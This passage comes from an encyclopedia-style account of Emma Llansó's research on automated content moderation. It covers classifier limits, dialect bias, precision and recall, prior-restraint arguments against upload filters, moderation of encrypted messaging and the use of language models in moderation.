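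GIFCT did commission the assessment, in its first year as an independent body. In late 2025 its members elected Discord and Twitch to a board that the founding companies had controlled, which GIFCT links to the assessment's recommendations. Civil-society representatives now hold a majority on the advisory committee, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*, though the committee can only advise. The letter was only one of several sources of pressure. Still, the groups that stayed outside got at least one of the things they asked for, and the companies could not cite those groups' membership as approval.

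There is no comparable public record of Twitter, Twitch or Spotify changing a policy on Llansó's advice. Such advice is usually private, so she may have had more influence than the record shows. The benefit to the companies is easier to see. In its document, Spotify introduces its council with a page on CDT's history and Llansó's expertise. Twitter could also end the arrangement at any time, and in December 2022, under its new owner Elon Musk, it dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting.

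## Research on the limits of automated content analysis

Hash matching finds only copies of files that somebody has already judged, so a company needs a person or a classifier to judge new posts. Between 2017 and 2021, Llansó published five pieces of research on how far to trust classifiers. She wrote one alone and four with co-authors, who share equal credit for the findings in those four. The pieces explain other people's technical research to policymakers and argue about what the law should do with it. None reports a new test of a classifier.

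### How a text classifier learns

CDT released the first paper, *Mixed Messages?*, in 2017, and a version appeared at an academic conference on fairness in computing the following February. Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018) argued that policymakers were wrong to think software could do the nuanced reading on a large scale that people do on a small one. They worried about companies removing posts and about governments mining social media for decisions on policing and immigration.

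Suppose a woman finds a note on her car and posts: "My neighbour left me this: 'Go back where you came from.'" She is reporting abuse, so a rule against hate speech should leave her alone. A company might build a classifier for that rule as follows:

1. People called annotators read thousands of posts and label each one "hate speech" or "not hate speech".
2. A learning program adjusts a model until its predictions mostly agree with the labels.
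3. The developers test the model on labelled posts that it has not seen.
4. On the live service, the model gives each new post a score, and the company chooses the score at which it will act.

If the neighbour's phrase is common in the posts labelled hateful and rare in the others, the woman's post will probably get a high score.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's summary of *Mixed Messages?* lists five limits. Classifiers work best on text similar to their training data, so one trained on newspaper comments may do badly on teenagers' jokes. They are likely to be less accurate for minority groups whose speech is scarce in that data. They need a precise definition of the content they are meant to detect, which policy debates tended not to provide. Annotators often disagree about the same post, which leaves no firm standard for measuring a model's accuracy. People can also still evade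 text filters easily. *Mixed Messages?* concluded that a person must review flagged posts.

The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the paper under a case in which Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest. A hate-speech classifier can cause the same kind of harm if officials act on its output before someone who knows the language checks it.

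### Early evidence on dialect and accuracy

Software usually has to identify a tweet's language before it can analyse it. Blodgett and O'Connor, in *Racial Disparity in NLP*, found that off-the-shelf tools mistook African-American users' tweets for non-English more often than white users' tweets. They first saw this in a sample of 200 tweets, and it persisted when they tested 20,000. A company that analyses only English posts would therefore miss some African-American users' tweets.

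Stronger evidence came after *Mixed Messages?*. MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased* describes tests of two systems on more than 100,000 tweets that people had labelled. One system wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets by African-American authors. On larger collections, including one of 5.4 million tweets, the systems were 1.5 times more likely to label African-American authors' posts offensive. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African-American English were twice as likely to be labelled offensive. These ratios alone could reflect a real difference in what people post, but the 46 per cent figure is harder to explain that way because annotators had already judged those tweets inoffensive.

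Some of the error came from the standard used to judge the models, because people disagree strongly about what counts as toxic. A model that must give one answer will be wrong according to some of them. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that models one might expect to be nearly perfect scored only 0.73 on toxic language, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They labelled misinformation correctly 62 per cent of the time. According to the same report, clearer definitions, which Duarte and colleagues had asked for, might not help, because annotators then suppress their real views to give the "right" answer.

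These results are dated because they describe models that companies have had years to replace. When violations are rare, though, even an accurate classifier can still flag more permitted posts than violating ones.

Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
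| Posts that break the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Posts that follow the rule | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8 per cent of the classifier's flags are right, because just 0.1 per cent of posts are violations and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A company could still truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, although a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

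Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, make this point about terrorist propaganda and call claims such as "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless. They prefer to measure recall, the share of violations that the classifier catches (90 per cent in the illustration), and precision, the share of flags that are right (8 per cent). They report that email providers consider a false-positive rate above roughly 0.1 per cent too high for a spam filter. Even at 0.1 per cent, slightly more than half of the flags in the illustration would be wrong.

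The same classifier could still help human moderators, who would find nine-tenths of the violations by reading 10,890 posts instead of a million. It becomes a problem when the company lets it remove all 10,890 without human review.

### Why better accuracy would not be enough

In April 2020, Llansó published a short article under her own name, *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Policymakers and companies were again promoting upload filtering, often presenting artificial intelligence as the answer to its problems. Llansó (2020) argued that no improvement in the technology would remove the main objection to filtering, which is that it is a prior restraint on speech.

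A prior restraint stops speech before publication. If a government prosecutes a newspaper after publication, it has to prove its case in court, and the public can read the article and judge the prosecution. If the government requires a licence first, the article may never appear, and the writer has to fight to get it released. US courts therefore presume that prior restraints are invalid.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows that a censorship procedure can be unconstitutional even when the censor would have made the right decision. Ronald Freedman was convicted for showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because the law neither required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected nor guaranteed a prompt court decision.

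An upload filter makes everyone submit their speech for approval. If it blocks a post, no reader can object, because no reader has seen it. Even a perfectly accurate filter could enforce a bad company rule, and the public would have little chance to see what it was suppressing.

Llansó had set out much of this reasoning two months earlier with three researchers based in Amsterdam and Brussels. Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, called automatic blocking before publication "the very definition of prior restraint". This was a position paper for a transatlantic working group of experts, and it went beyond prior restraint. It recommended that:

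- no law should require filters or make legal protection depend on using them
- companies should disclose how they use automation and give researchers data
- people should be able to scrutinise automated decisions and correct wrong ones
- governments should treat the regulation of ranking as seriously as the removal of posts, since a post that nobody sees has in effect gone

### Does the argument apply to companies?

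The First Amendment does not bind Facebook, which is a private company. Armijo, writing in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal*, accepts this and argues that a company's moderation is itself protected speech even when an algorithm does it, so users have no First Amendment claim and the government may not interfere. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in Colorado's law review, argues instead that a company that hands editorial choices to AI gives up control over them and deserves less protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed under its own content rules as expression, which favours Armijo's view, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same would hold if AI made the choices.

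But Armijo also thinks that filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint. Users get no advance notice and no reasons an ordinary person could understand, and the filter inevitably blocks too much. He wants companies to offer the procedural rights that governments must provide under the First Amendment. His conclusion is close to Llansó's, although he rejects the legal claim that would force companies to comply.

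Governments are often involved in companies' filtering. Bloch-Wehba's *Automation in Moderation* (2020) describes laws in Germany, Australia and the European Union that demand fast removal, sometimes within twenty-four hours, and leave companies to work out how. EFF argues that filtering becomes effectively mandatory when the legal risk of not filtering is too great. Llansó and colleagues made a similar distinction, opposing mandatory filters and preferring voluntary ones with safeguards. The prior-restraint argument is therefore strong against a filter that the state demands, openly or through the threat of liability, but in the United States it has no legal force against one that a company freely chose, where it is an argument about good practice.

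European law is less favourable to Llansó's thesis. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright rule, although it recognised that large services could comply only by checking uploads automatically. The court held that a filter that could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. On this view accuracy matters, because an accurate enough filter with safeguards can be legal. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, takes a similar approach and asks which human-rights safeguards upload filters need, both when the law requires the filters and when companies adopt them voluntarily.

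### Does volume leave any alternative?

The other, practical objection is that there is far too much content for people to check unaided. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2022), from the Washington think tank AEI, gives figures of 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video a day. Llansó and colleagues conceded much of the point, writing that without AI, online media would increasingly resemble an inbox without a spam filter. They also noted that advance screening for spam, malware and child abuse material was broadly accepted.

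Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that if moderation at this volume always involves error, the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. For example, a company might reasonably accept more wrong removals during a pandemic if the alternative is leaving dangerous medical advice online. This approach conflicts with the case-by-case way human-rights lawyers usually work. Llansó and colleagues acknowledged the tension between statistical evaluation and individual rights but did not resolve it.

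Tarleton Gillespie argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should." The size of the platforms is the usual justification for automation, but it does not determine how much of the decision software should make. A company can use software to find suspicious posts and still leave them up until a person reviews them. Many services, especially small ones, already wait for users to report posts.

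Waiting can let harmful material spread, however. Bloch-Wehba recounts that after the Christchurch attack, millions of people viewed the gunman's video while YouTube and Facebook struggled to keep it offline. Appeals are also a weaker remedy than they seem. CDT's 2021 paper on encryption cites figures showing that over six months of 2019, Facebook removed 4.8 billion pieces of content, users appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of the removals, and the company restored 10.1 million items. That suggests at least a fifth of appeals succeeded, and that many other people with a good case may never have appealed.

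The volume of posts therefore justifies using software to sort them for review, and it may justify blocking a few kinds of material in advance. Child abuse images are the easiest case because they are illegal in any context. The woman's post is much harder, because her complaint uses words that would be abuse if her neighbour posted them.

### Images, video and encrypted messages

*Do You See What I See?* extended the earlier work on text by covering images, audio and video. Llansó wrote it with Carey Shenkman, a human-rights lawyer, and Dhanaraj Thakur, CDT's research director. They reviewed technical research and interviewed experts, and found that software was fairly good at detecting objective features such as blood, clear nudity or a particular object. It was worse at interpreting what was happening in a scene, and found live video and subjective context very difficult to analyze.

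Their examples show that these models processed images differently from people. After researchers slightly altered a photograph of skiers, Google's image software labelled it "dog" with 91 per cent confidence. Another model, which estimated people's ages, had learned to associate old age with not smiling. A photograph of baked goods might advertise a cake sale or illegal drugs, depending on the message beside it. Training data was plentiful for nudity but scarce for some of the most serious material, including terrorist propaganda and real shootings.

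The pandemic gave Shenkman and colleagues a large, unplanned trial of automated moderation, as companies sent moderators home and relied more on software. *Politico* reported that removals rose sharply while the tools caught far less of the questionable content. Many other things changed in those months, so the episode does not isolate the software's effect. The researchers recommended that companies seldom use such tools without human review and that laws never require automated filtering.

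End-to-end encryption raises a different problem. Only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot run its contents through a classifier. In August 2021, Llansó and six co-authors reviewed proposals for moderating such services. Their paper, *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), presents its views as CDT's. They asked whether each method let anyone outside the conversation learn something about a message without a participant's consent.

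| Method | How it works | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| User reporting | A recipient sends the message to the company, sometimes with cryptographic proof of who sent it | Keeps the guarantees |
| Metadata analysis | Software looks for suspicious patterns, such as unusual numbers of messages | Keeps them if it stays on the user's device |
| Tracing | The company follows a reported message back through everyone who forwarded it | Breaks them |
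| Hash scanning | Software compares files with a list of banned material on the device or a server | Breaks them or creates new security risks |
| Classifier on the device | A model warns the user and tells nobody else | Possibly compatible, but needs more research |

The authors recommended more research on methods that preserve the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, particularly on getting users to report abuse. They cited WhatsApp's statement that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month suspected of sharing child abuse material, using information such as unencrypted profile pictures. They also cited a study in which 84 per cent of reported child abuse images had been reported only once, so a list of known images would miss much of the material.

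This account of how each method affects privacy is persuasive, but it is less decisive about policy because its verdicts follow from the authors' strict definition of the guarantee. A legislator who would accept some loss of privacy to catch more abusers needs to know how many each method would catch, and the authors called for better measurement. User reporting also has a gap, because two people who both want to exchange illegal images will not report each other.

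### Moderation by large language models

All five publications came out before companies began to adopt large language models for moderation. The 2020 position paper discusses an early one, OpenAI's GPT-2, but only as a generator of text. Llansó has since taught a course on generative AI and free speech, but its title does not show what she thinks of using such models for moderation.

Several of the technical limits have eased. A company can now give a language model its written rule and the whole conversation without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. A current model can usually identify that the woman is quoting her neighbour and generate a sentence explaining this. The position paper cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that existing techniques might have reached their limits, but that view has not held up well.

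In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) thinks language models could benefit free expression by making moderation more consistent and more narrowly tailored. A company might then remove someone who wrote a threatening sentence from a discussion without silencing everyone who used the same word. EFF also thinks AI models could become more precise and reduce over-removal, but considers the question unsettled.

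People still disagree about what is hateful, and a model cannot use context it has not been given, such as whether two users trading insults are old friends. A model's stated reason for a decision may not be the actual one. People whose posts are blocked also still have a strong incentive to evade detection.

Lower error rates would nonetheless make a large difference. If the classifier in the illustration wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of harmless posts, about 90 per cent of its flags would be right instead of 8 per cent. At 500 million posts a day, it would still wrongly flag roughly 50,000. The people who posted them would need notice and a way to appeal, which the company would have to set up however accurate its model was.

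According to EFF, platforms increasingly rely on automated systems to enforce their rules, but many of the transparency and due-process safeguards that civil society asked for "have yet to be fully realized".
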